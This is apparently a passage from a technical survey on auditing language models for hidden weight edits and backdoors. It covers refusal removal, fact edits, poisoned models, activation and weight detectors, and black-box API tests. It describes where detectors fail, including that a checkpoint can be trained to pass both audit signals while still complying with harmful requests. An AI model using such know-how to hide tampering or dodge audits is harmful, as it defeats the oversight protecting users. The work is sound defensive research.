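Training also creates unusually large and small singular values. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B with the random baseline. Freshly initialised matrices matched the baseline, but after training many had singular values outside the predicted range. The corresponding input directions tended to match the main directions in the model's activations, so these directions seem to hold things the model had learned.

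A model's own large singular values can obscure the weight change that adds a fact. This may be why Youssef and colleagues found ROME edits spread over several parts of Llama 3's matrices, which makes the edits harder to find in practice than in theory.

Training also affects the smallest singular values. In the middle layer of Pythia that Staats and colleagues examined, the down-projection had unusually small singular values, and their directions aligned with the activations only late in training. A very small value in such a matrix could therefore be a normal result of training. Llama's down-projection had no such values in the same layer, so the missing-direction check is more likely to work there. The attention output matrices stayed closest to the random baseline, but they are square, and the baseline for square matrices extends to zero.

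Pooling doesn't fully solve this, because matrices in the same model aren't independent. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) found that attention outputs write more strongly to certain residual-stream dimensions throughout a model. In Llama 2 7B, one dimension had unusually large output weights in all 32 layers. Another dimension may likewise have unusually small weights across layers, and the pooled singular values would then spread far beyond the range of 0.92 to 1.08.

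Dewage and colleagues treat the random-matrix threshold as only approximate for trained weights. When they deleted some of the singular values it classed as noise, Llama 1 and Llama 2 lost 6 to 13 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. An auditor shouldn't use the theoretical edges as alarm cut-offs. It would be safer to run the same check on several unedited models with the same architecture and see how small their smallest pooled values are.

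### Searching for backdoors without a reference

The published experiments done without an original model are mostly about backdoors created by training. They show how much an auditor loses by not having the original, but they don't measure how well an auditor can detect closed-form edits.

Zhong and Raghunathan tried WeightWatch, their method for monitoring a fine-tuned model, without subtracting the base model's weights. They took the largest singular vectors of the candidate's own weight matrices and watched for unusual activations along them. They tested this on five models with backdoors from poisoned reinforcement learning. The table shows how many responses the method flagged when the prompt contained the secret trigger.

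| Model | Triggered responses flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 9.7% |
| trojan3 | 45.1% | 9.8% |
| trojan4 | 43.1% | 10.1% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 9.7% |

Without the original weights, the method worked perfectly on two of the five models, but on trojan1 it flagged triggered responses less often than ordinary text. When it used weight differences, it caught at least 99% of triggered responses in all five, with a false positive rate of about 1%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise left over from the models' random initialisation causes most of the drop in performance. An auditor can't tell in advance whether a candidate model will behave like trojan1 or trojan2, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model is unedited.

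For a projection, the largest singular vectors are also the wrong place to look, since the removed direction belongs to one of the smallest.

Tanveer's scanner can also work without a reference model, and the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour it causes. In this mode it examines outputs and activations instead of comparing weights. It feeds the model rare and special tokens, records unusual activations, and checks the generated text for suspicious actions such as requests to run a program. It then labels the model backdoored, suspicious or clean.

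The scanner labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious. It also labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious, because rare tokens often produce odd activations in normal models. The suspicious label therefore didn't help distinguish clean models from backdoored ones, and the scanner cleared no models.

The "backdoored" label looks much more useful, since no clean model received it. But Tanveer refined the rules on models from the same collection, so this result is weak evidence of how they would perform on new ones. Even zero false alarms on 17 new clean models would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 16%.

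The successful cases were also unusually easy to recognise once the scanner had found the trigger. In a modified Llama 3.1 8B, six candidate tokens each led to a request to open the calculator program. PoisonGPT's changed fact about the moon landing involves no rare token or suspicious action, so this kind of scanner would probably miss it. Tanveer's study also concentrates on changes found by repeated gradient steps, which are closer to training than to closed-form edits.

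### AI models that read weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify the purpose of small neural networks from their raw weights. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the work in a three-day sprint and tested whether this ability could help an auditor.

Astra received two small language models, each with 190 million weights written out as plain text. It could read and write files but couldn't run code. It had to choose which of the two models was poisoned. The poisoned model produced gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword.

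When the poisoned examples were mixed in throughout training, Astra chose correctly in 10 of 10 runs. When they came only in extra training at the end, it chose correctly in 7 of 10, and random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. Goworek and colleagues think the results differed because the model poisoned at the end was the clean model plus small changes spread over all the weights, whereas the model poisoned throughout was trained separately from the start.

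Astra's reasoning was less impressive than its score. In the first case, it noticed that several rarely used tokens had trained embeddings in one model and apparently untouched ones in the other. It thought those tokens were the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish in the poisoned examples. In the second case, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop early, and it never found the keyword.

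Astra also had a clean model for comparison. A real auditor without the original has only one checkpoint and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it. The clue about untouched tokens might still help, because embeddings for tokens that almost never occur in ordinary text should look nearly untrained.

In another test, Astra received a base model and two LoRA adapters and had to pick the malicious adapter. It succeeded in 23 of 32 trials when the malicious adapter made the model lie or run a scam. Guessing would do at least this well only about 1% of the time, but all the trials reused the same four adapters. When the malicious adapter contained a backdoor, Astra was right in 13 of 32 trials at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, no better than guessing.

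All of these changes came from training, but Goworek and colleagues also examined networks whose weights Astra had written directly. These were easy to distinguish from trained networks. Astra's network for the video game Breakout had only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486, with a typical size of 10, while a trained network used nearly all its weights, with a typical size of 0.08. Using Python to analyse the weights, two AI models each translated Astra's network into a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

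A closed-form edit to a language model would be much less conspicuous, because almost everything in the matrix still comes from training. But an AI model with access to code could run the pooled check and investigate whatever it found. Nobody seems to have tried this on abliterated checkpoints.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some changes are provably undetectable by any practical test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) study backdoors in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Such a backdoor lets whoever holds a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. They prove separate results for an auditor who can only query the model and for one who can see the weights.

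The result for queries assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Under that assumption, anyone can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the original and backdoored versions give different answers, however it chooses its queries. The theorem does not cover an auditor who can inspect the weights, and comparing the two versions' files would show that something had changed.

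The result for visible weights is stronger but much narrower. It applies to two simple kinds of classifier, one that uses random Fourier features (a fixed set of random wave functions of the input) and one that is a network with a single hidden layer of random units. In both, a dishonest trainer plants a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used in training. Even with access to the complete model and the training data, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one.

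This depends on the unproven assumption that certain problems can't be solved efficiently. For the random Fourier features, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, whose difficulty rests on that of lattice problems. For the one-layer network, it is sparse PCA, which means finding a hidden direction with few nonzero entries in random data.

If their assumptions hold, Goldwasser and colleagues rule out an efficient test that could certify any model as free of backdoors from its weights alone. They don't show that abliteration or a ROME edit is undetectable. Their result for visible weights doesn't cover transformers or changes to a finished model.

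*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) later proved a limit on hiding backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If the attacker's training taught the model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. The defender still has to obtain those examples, and the theorem covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes backdoors written directly into the weights, so it does not apply to closed-form edits.

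## Probing activations and combining them with weight evidence

Weight differences can show that someone removed a direction from a model, but not whether the model still refuses harmful requests. An auditor who can run the candidate model can investigate this by recording its activations on harmful and harmless prompts and comparing the averages. In a model trained to refuse, these averages are usually far apart before the model begins its answer. If someone removes the refusal mechanism, the averages move closer together, or the difference between them points in a new direction.

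### The refusal gap

The auditor first runs the original on both kinds of prompt. Let r be the vector of length 1 that points from its average activation on harmless prompts to its average on harmful ones. A model's gap is the distance between its two averages along r. Hurtado's activation score divides the candidate's gap by the original's:

ρ = gap of the candidate / gap of the original

The score is near 1 if the candidate still has the original's refusal mechanism, and it falls towards 0 as that mechanism disappears. The score is a ratio, so the auditor can use the same threshold for models whose activations differ in magnitude.

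For example, suppose activations have two dimensions and the original model's harmful average minus its harmless average is (4, 3). This difference has length 5, so r = (0.8, 0.6) and the gap along r is 5. If an edit removes everything along the first axis, the difference becomes (0, 3). The gap along r is then 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so ρ = 1.8 / 5 = 0.36.

A scan of the candidate alone could miss this edit. It would measure a gap of 3 along the candidate's own direction, (0, 1). If the activations for individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.6, the two groups are 5 standard deviations apart, which is still a clear separation, though smaller than the original's 8.3. The scan would show that the candidate distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, but not that it does so along a different direction from the original.

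Hurtado used 500 harmful prompts from public safety benchmarks, each paired with a harmless prompt that was on a similar topic and began with the same verb, so that r would reflect refusal and not subject or wording. The score uses activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the middle third of the layers. When Hurtado removed the refusal direction from a model as a control, ρ fell to about 0, and an automated judge rated 75% of the model's answers to harmful prompts unsafe.

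Abliteration also makes activations shorter, which could lower the gap by itself. Hurtado therefore repeated the measurement on two families of abliterated models with every activation scaled to the same length. The scores rose only from 0.04–0.24 to 0.07–0.32, so most of the drop came from the change in direction.

### AMS and its blind spots

AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner) is an open-source tool from Google that can scan a candidate without an original to compare it with. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes how AMS works and tests it on 14 models. AMS uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests the model should refuse. For each concept, it finds the layer where the activations for the two sides of the pairs are furthest apart,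 measured in standard deviations (σ). A model passes above 3.5σ, gets a warning between 2σ and 3.5σ, and counts as critical below 2σ.

A second mode compares the candidate with a stored baseline for the model it is supposed to be. The cosine between the two directions must be above 0.8, and the separation must have changed by less than 20%. A baseline takes about 50 KB, so a hub could easily store one for every major release.

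Messenger sorts the altered models into four classes. The separations in the table are for harmful content.

| Class | Example | Separation | Cosine with the original's direction | Scan without a baseline | Comparison with a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training removed or never done | Llama 3.1 8B base model, Dolphin fine-tunes | 0.5σ–1.4σ | 0.38 for one Dolphin model | Detected | Detected |
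| Abliteration that reduces separation | Abliterated Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3σ, down from 5.7σ | 0.45 on average | Warning | Detected |
| Abliteration that mainly rotates the direction | Abliterated Gemma 2 9B | 4.5σ, down from 4.7σ | 0.84 on average | Missed | Doubtful |
| Fine-tuning that preserves the activations | DarkIdol, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5σ, down from 5.7σ | Largely unchanged | Missed | Missed |

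The two abliterated models differ partly because of their architectures. Gemma 2 normalises the output of each writer matrix before adding it to the residual stream. This rescales the dimensions by different amounts, so an output perpendicular to r may not stay perpendicular. The Gemma model's uploader reported that the usual weight edit didn't work as expected for this reason, and used a modified procedure.

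Messenger counts the Gemma edit as detected by the comparison with a baseline, but the numbers don't clearly support this. At the layer where the unedited Gemma has its greatest separation, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by 15%, both within the limits. Some layers had cosines below 0.8, but none below 0.70. The tool's documentation, PyPI's *AMS*, gives a limit of 0.7 instead of 0.8, and hardly any layer would fail that.

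AMS can't detect the fourth class. DarkIdol complied with 19 of 20 harmful requests, yet its separation stayed above 4σ at every layer Messenger tried. Its maker hasn't published how it was trained. AMS would also miss an edit confined to the output layer, because the middle-layer activations would stay the same. An auditor who had the original would see such an edit in the tensor map.

To estimate how well the thresholds work on new models, Messenger left out one model at a time, recalculated the thresholds from the other 13 and classified the one left out. This gave the expected class for 10 of 14 models (71%). With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 45% to 88%.

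One of the four errors involved an official release, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which scored only 1.39σ. Messenger considers the alarm justified because the model's compliance score on harmful requests was 95%. For an auditor looking for undisclosed edits, it is still a false positive, because the weights are exactly as Mistral published them. The scan also flags unmodified base models, which never had safety training. Without a baseline, a low score therefore shows that a model's refusal mechanism is weak but not whether someone weakened it.

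The individual measurements are also imprecise. Messenger resampled the 16 prompt pairs 1,000 times for each model and concept. The 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4σ, and 26 of the 42 included the pass mark. The intervals aren't fully reliable either. The highest score, 8.37σ for Llama 3.2 3B, was above its interval of 3.64σ to 7.95σ, and the two base models' scores were slightly below their intervals. Messenger recommends using the lower end of the interval as the score, but then only two of the seven official instruction-tuned models would pass.

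High scores are partly an artefact of using the same 32 prompts to choose the direction and to measure the separation along it. If harmful and harmless prompts produced no real difference and the activations varied equally along k independent directions, the two groups would still appear about √(k/8) standard deviations apart, or 3.5 when k is 98. The bias is probably smaller in practice, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others and the base models scored below 0.7 standard deviations. Measuring the separation on new prompts would remove this bias.

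The scores are also only loosely related to behaviour. Across the 14 models, the correlation between separation and compliance was −0.55, so separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation was −0.42 and was not statistically significant.

Google's early claims for the tool were more confident. In April, *Introducing AMS* (2026) said the tool could establish in 10 to 40 seconds whether a downloaded model was safe to run. The preprint from the same month, *AMS* (2026), included only one abliterated model, the Llama version that gets a warning. It suggested that DarkIdol might have passed because its uploader had mislabelled it as uncensored, but the later compliance test showed the label was right. Messenger now advises testing the behaviour of every model that passes the scan.

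AMS seems to work well on quantised models, where weight evidence is weakest. Quantising Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits lowered its harmful-content score only from 5.67σ to 5.42σ. So the auditor should rely more on the activations if the candidate is quantised, although Messenger tested this on only two models.

### Adding the two signals

Hurtado combines the gap ratio with rank-one energy, E₁. The method expresses each signal as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for a reference set of checkpoints, then adds the two:

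s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

The minus sign makes a small gap count as evidence of an edit. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that ρ has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 in the reference set, and that E₁ has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Candidate | ρ | E₁ | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple abliteration | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 |
| Removal of several refusal directions | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5 |
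| Harmless LoRA | 1.1 | 0.75 | −1.5 + 0.5 = −1.0 |
| Harmless full fine-tune | 1.1 | 0.3 | −1.5 − 1.0 = −2.5 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the gap ratio alone would miss the second model, and rank-one energy alone would wrongly flag the third. A threshold of 0 on the sum classifies all four models correctly.

Hurtado could process 71 of the registry's 273 checkpoints, and the test used the 57 of those that no longer refused harmful requests. The 37 benign checkpoints were 26 fine-tunes, nine merges and two instruction-tuned models. The registry covers the Qwen, DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

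The positive group includes uncensored fine-tunes as well as closed-form edits, because Hurtado's selection rule admits both. It excludes edits that failed to remove refusal. An auditor looking for any undisclosed edit would want to catch those too, and the detection rate for them could be lower.

The table compares the combined audit with its two parts and with Hurtado's versions of the two AMS modes. For the last two columns, Hurtado set the threshold on three families and tested it on the fourth.

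| Detector | AUROC | Held-out detection rate | Held-out false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both signals | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |
| Gap ratio | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Rank-one energy | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| AMS with a baseline | 0.66 | 42% | 20% |
| AMS without a baseline | – | 35% | 6% |

Adding the gap ratio to rank-one energy improves AUROC by only 0.04 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.09). But on unfamiliar families, it raises the detection rate from 72% to 90% with no increase in false positives. Hurtado also tried fitting a weight for each signal, which worked no better than adding them.

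The poor results for AMS with a baseline call for some caution. Hurtado describes this version as comparing the candidate's separation with the original's, but Messenger's comparison also checks the direction, and that check matters most for rotated refusals.

Hurtado reports that the combined audit missed only 4 of the 57 uncensored checkpoints, but the threshold was set on the same data. On held-out families, the audit detected 90%, so it missed about six.

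### What each signal misses

The gap ratio misses edits that don't act mainly along r. In Hurtado's control with a direction perpendicular to r, the gap ratio stayed at 0.99, and only the rank-one energy revealed the edit. The model still refused, so flagging it would be a true positive in a search for undisclosed edits but a false positive in a search for missing refusals.

The gap ratio can also miss Heretic's edits. Hurtado explains that r captures only part of the change when someone removes refusal along several directions at once. The audit relies on rank-one energy here too.

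Reasoning models are harder to audit with the gap ratio because the decision to refuse can form in the chain of thought they write before answering. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed about refusal much more often than answers from different chains.

In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the chain of thought could determine whether the model complied. For a request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when the chain began with the model trying to work out how someone might commit it, and 0.00 when it began by noting that someone was asking how to do it. A measurement at the end of the prompt comes too early to capture this difference.

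An auditor could therefore take a second measurement later in the text. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, in three reasoning models, activations for harmful and harmless prompts were only weakly separated during the reasoning but clearly separated just before the answer. The original and the candidate may write different chains of thought, so the auditor might have to give both models the same one to make the measurements comparable. Nobody seems to have tested this later measurement as a way to detect edits.

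Rank-one energy has the opposite weakness, because harmless low-rank training can make it high. The gap ratio usually corrects for this, since a LoRA trained on medical questions, for example, should leave the refusal gap close to its original size.

Neither signal is suited to fact edits. A single ROME edit in the middle third of GPT-J would change one matrix, which would have an energy of about 1. But those layers contain 20 writer matrices, so the average would be only 0.05 if the auditor counted the 19 unchanged ones as zero. GPT-J was also never trained to refuse, so its refusal gap is probably small, and dividing by it would mostly amplify noise. The audit would almost certainly miss PoisonGPT, which a tensor map would expose immediately.

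AMS lets users supply their own prompt pairs, so an auditor could probe for changes to other behaviour, such as political opinions. As with any behavioural test, the auditor would first have to guess what had changed.

### False alarms on merges and hardened models

With the threshold set on the full test set, the combined audit wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 benign checkpoints. These were three of the 26 fine-tunes (12%) and two of the nine merges (22%). Hurtado concludes that the false alarms are concentrated in merges, but the numbers are too small to show this. If five of these 35 models were flagged at random, at least two would be merges 38% of the time.

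A flagged merge may also have inherited an abliteration, so the auditor should examine its ingredients before dismissing the flag as a false alarm.

Safety hardening, which strengthens a model's refusals, could cause more false alarms. After Hurtado retrained the abliterated model to refuse, it refused every harmful prompt in the test but still had a rank-one energy of 1.0. Checking whether the weight change lay along the refusal direction didn't help, because hardening changes the model along that direction too.

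A hardened model might still pass the gap-ratio test, since strong refusals should go with a large gap. But Hurtado doesn't report the gap for this model, and the test set contained no hardened models.

Weights can reveal whether training strengthened or weakened refusals if the auditor has examples of both. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, fine-tuned copies of the same model to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do harmless tasks. Their method, TRACE, averages the weight differences from the compliant copies to get one reference, μ_C, and combines those from the other copies into a second, μ_N. It then looks for the non-negative coefficients that best reproduce the candidate's difference:

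ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

The score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). With coefficients of 0.3 and 0.9, for example, it is 0.25.

The most relevant test used pairs of models whose training data differed only in the answers to harmful prompts. One model in each pair learned to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE told them apart with an average AUROC of 0.99 across four base models. An adapted version of WeightWatch reached only 0.57, and *CANARY* (2026), which looks for harmful fine-tuning in a model's activations, reached 0.66.

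TRACE wouldn't work on a typical abliteration without changes. By default, it examines only the query and value projections, which most abliterations don't change. In those matrices, ΔW and both coefficients would be zero, and the score would be too, because the formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator. A harmless fine-tune gets a similarly low score. An auditor would need to include the writer matrices and build references from known abliterations and hardened models. Bao and colleagues found that four to eight references of each kind were nearly as good as sixteen, so few examples would be needed.

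### From a flag to a probability

In the earlier example, where a hub runs this audit on 1,000 uploads and ten of them are edited, only 9 of the 118 flags are correct, or about one in thirteen.

With odds, the auditor can do the same calculation for any share of edited models. After a flag, the auditor multiplies the prior odds that the model is edited by the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate, which is 0.90/0.11, or about 8. The odds here start at 10 to 990, or 1 to 99, and rise to about 1 to 12.

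The share of edited uploads is unknown, but counts of openly altered models suggest a range. Messenger cites a study that found 8,608 of them, about 0.3% of the 2.9 million repositories that *modelDNA* reports for July 2026. At that share, about one in 42 flags would be correct. At 1.7%, the highest share among the counts given earlier, about one in eight would be correct.

The false positive rate is uncertain because it comes from only 37 benign checkpoints. Its 95% interval is 3% to 22%, which would give between 30 and 218 false alarms in the example with ten edited models. Between 4% and 23% of the flags would be correct.

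A hub could reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold. Hurtado chose the threshold that maximises the detection rate minus the false positive rate, which suits a test set where edited and unedited models are about equally common. If 1% of uploads are edited, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%, with no loss of detection, for half the flags to be correct. Showing that a threshold achieves that rate would take about 330 benign checkpoints with no false alarms, nine times as many as Hurtado had.

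The threshold may also need to change over time. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines this problem in activation probes used as safety filters, whose fixed thresholds can fail after the developer updates the underlying model. Hurtado's score also depends on the averages and standard deviations of the reference set. If a hub recalculated them from its own uploads, most of which are probably unedited, the same checkpoint would get a different score. The hub should therefore keep both these values and the threshold fixed between checks, and recheck them whenever a new model family appears.

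A flag at these rates is a reason to review a model but does not prove that it was edited. Hurtado recommends reporting both signals with every flag so that a reviewer can see what caused it. If the gap is small and the energy is high, the reviewer should test whether the weight difference has the form of a projection. If the energy is high but the gap is normal, a harmless LoRA is a likely explanation, though an edit along several directions is also possible. A small gap with low energy suggests that training removed the refusals.

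A negative result is more informative in ordinary screening. Of the 882 models that pass the audit in the example, only one is edited, so the probability of an edit falls from 1% to about 0.1%. The lower probability doesn't apply when the model's owner knows the test, because Hurtado showed that someone with full access to a model's weights could train a checkpoint that passed both signals and still complied with harmful requests.

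The combined audit also needs an authentic original, which is often hard to identify. *modelDNA* cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. For those models, a hub would have to find the parent first, and any mistakes in that step would add to the audit's own errors.

### Labels from automated judges

Hurtado's results depend on an automated judge, Qwen3Guard, to determine which checkpoints no longer refused. Granite Guardian, a judge from another developer, assessed the 59 checkpoints with saved answers and agreed on 55. In three of the four disagreements, the model complied but Granite Guardian classified nothing it produced as harmful. This is good agreement for two judges that measure slightly different things, but no human checked the labels. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025), which also tested abliterated models, had people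 label ten prompts and then used the automated judge that best matched their labels.

Messenger's compliance scores come from a cruder method, a search for typical refusal phrases in the first 250 characters of each answer. A model that declines in unusual words would count as compliant. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026) found that this kind of text matching misses some refusals.

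That study also bears on Hurtado's proposal to add a second probe for harmfulness, which might flag a checkpoint that the gap ratio had cleared. Hurtado proposes this because models seem to represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. In the study, activations just before the answer identified 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false alarm rate. However, the extra detections followed the model's decision to refuse. A harmfulness probe might therefore add little independent evidence, though the study classified individual prompts, not whole checkpoints.

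### Independent tests

No other group seems to have repeated Hurtado's combined audit. The code and the list of checkpoints are available only on request, which makes replication harder. The Cleave study described earlier provides a partial check on the weight signal. Its detection rate for rank-one energy was 74%, close to Hurtado's held-out rate of 72%. It had no false alarms, compared with Hurtado's 4 among 37, but with so few controls the difference could easily be chance.

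*Safety-Alignment Removal as a Model-Identity Failure* (Coslett, 2026) treats an abliterated model as having lost its identity. The method compares a fingerprint of the model's internal structure with that of the original, rather than looking for refusal specifically. For published checkpoints from several refusal-removal tools and two model families, the deviation ranged from 7.6 to more than 2,300 times the limit for accepting a model as unchanged.

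These multiples show the edits are easy to measure, but they aren't error rates. A harmless fine-tune also changes a model's internal structure, so an auditor would need to know how far ordinary fine-tunes and merges deviate on the same scale. If they also exceed the limit, the method can confirm that a service is running the exact model it claims, but it can't distinguish abliterated models from legitimate derivatives. Coslett's company has patent applications pending on the method, so an independent test on Hurtado's 37 benign checkpoints would be especially useful.

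## Testing a model that can only be queried

Many users of open-weight models pay a provider to run the model and query it through an API instead of downloading it. The provider names a published model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, but customers can't check the weights because they receive only text. The service could be running an abliterated copy, or one edited to change a fact, and the provider might not know.

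Because the original weights are public, an auditor can run an authentic copy and compare its answers with the provider's. A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, one differing answer is weak evidence of an edit, so the auditor collects many answers from both sides and uses a two-sample test to estimate how often two samples from the same model would differ this much. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real difference.

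### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistic called Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD). They take pairs of answers to the same prompt, count the positions where both have the same token, and compute

MMD = (average matches within the local sample) + (average matches within the provider's sample) − 2 × (average matches between the samples)

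Suppose the local copy completes a prompt with "the red car" and "the red bus", and the provider's model completes it with "a blue car" and "a blue bus". The two local answers match each other in two positions, and so do the provider's two answers. Of the four pairs that combine a local answer with a provider answer, two match in one position and two match in none, so the average is 0.5. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. For two samples from the same model, it would be about 0.

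To find out whether an MMD of 3 could be due to chance, the auditor pools the answers, splits them again at random and recomputes the MMD. The four answers can form two pairs in three ways, which give values of 3, 0 and −3. The real split has the highest value, but a random split would equal it one time in three, so the auditor needs more answers.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and sampled an average of ten completions per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. At a false positive rate of 5%, their test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of Mistral and Llama models. It also detected fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples. The test worked even when the training data was code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

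They then tested 31 endpoints (one model at one provider) in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. According to the paper, nobody at the company saw the results before publication.

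*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) reports weaker results from the same test. The test's power against 8-bit copies of smaller models stayed below 20%. For larger models, it fell to about the false positive rate when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy. This drop is expected because the number of samples a test needs grows with the inverse square of the altered share. At one fifth, the auditor needs about 25 times as many samples as when every answer comes from the copy.

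Simpler checks did worse. Classifiers trained to tell a quantised model's text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family, and questions about its size or quantisation got a correct answer less than 5% of the time. An abliterated Llama would presumably still identify itself as Llama, so asking would not reveal the edit.

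### Tests that need fewer queries

A provider usually charges for every answer, while running the local copy takes only computing time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a method that sends the provider 100 ordinary prompts once each and runs each prompt 100 times locally. The method scores every answer by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens among the possible next tokens. If the provider's answer scores above 97 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.97. When the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a standard statistical test measures any departure from that.

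Zhu and colleagues mixed altered and authentic answers in every proportion and averaged their test's power (its detection rate) across the mixtures. A useless test would score 0.05. Theirs scored 0.86 to 0.90 when a hidden system prompt (instructions the provider adds to every request) told the model to ignore its safety training. It scored 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit quantisation, but only 0.05 against 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. It also detected LoRA fine-tuning within the first pass through the training data.

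Prompts designed to detect tampering can reduce the number of queries much further. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends the sensitive-sample fingerprints described earlier to language models. For each prompt, it records the 50 most likely next tokens, and any token outside that list counts as evidence of tampering. Five prompts detected at least 99.2% of fine-tuned, backdoored and quantised models. However, the prompts are gibberish that a provider could easily notice. More natural prompts detected 93.4% in a test on one small model.

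Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and repeats this ten times. It averages each token's log-probability and compares the averages with earlier ones from the same endpoint. The test reached an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. LoRA was harder to detect than full fine-tuning because it changed the weights much less. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned log-probabilities.

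For services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where two tokens are tied for the highest score. If d is the gap between the two tokens' scores and T is the temperature, the leading token has probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). At a tie, d is 0 and each token appears half the time. If an edit raises d to 0.01, the leading token's probability rises to only 50.25% at T = 1, but to more than 99.99% at T = 0.001. At low temperature, a tiny change in the weights can therefore greatly change how often each token appears.

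Rounding and small variations between runs make exact ties common enough in practice, though in theory they should almost never happen. Searches found tied prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Three samples from one tied prompt would be identical a quarter of the time by chance, so the method, B3IT, combines five prompts. It reached an AUROC of 0.90, while Gao and colleagues' test reached 0.61 at a similar cost. B3IT monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. For one of the eight, Together AI's changelog showed that the company had redirected requests for a 7B Mistral model to a 14B one.

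B3IT and log-probability tracking both compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't detect an edit that was there from the start. Tied prompts transfer only to a limited extent between providers of the same model, so a local copy is a poor baseline for B3IT.

| Test | Answers per check | Result | Changes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 250, up to 50 tokens each | 77.4% median power at 5% false positives | Quantisation, watermarks, fine-tuning, other models |
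| Rank-based test | 100, up to 30 tokens each | 0.39–0.64 average power for 4-bit copies | Quantisation, system prompts, LoRA, other models |
| ESF | 5 tokens | At least 99.2% detected | Fine-tuning, trained backdoors, quantisation, other models |
| Log-probability tracking | 10 tokens, plus a baseline | AUROC 0.915 | Fine-tuning, LoRA, pruning, random noise |
| B3IT | 15 tokens, plus a baseline | AUROC 0.90 | Fine-tuning, LoRA, pruning, random noise |

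None of these studies tested a directional projection, a fact edit or a merge. Quantisation and pruning also follow formulas, but they change weights throughout a model. The theory behind the two most efficient text-only tests doesn't show that they would detect these edits either. Bai and colleagues assume a random change spread evenly over all the weights. The argument for tied prompts applies to almost every direction of change, except those that leave the gap between the tied tokens unchanged. A good fact edit leaves that gap nearly unchanged for every prompt unrelated to the fact.

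### How many queries an edit would take

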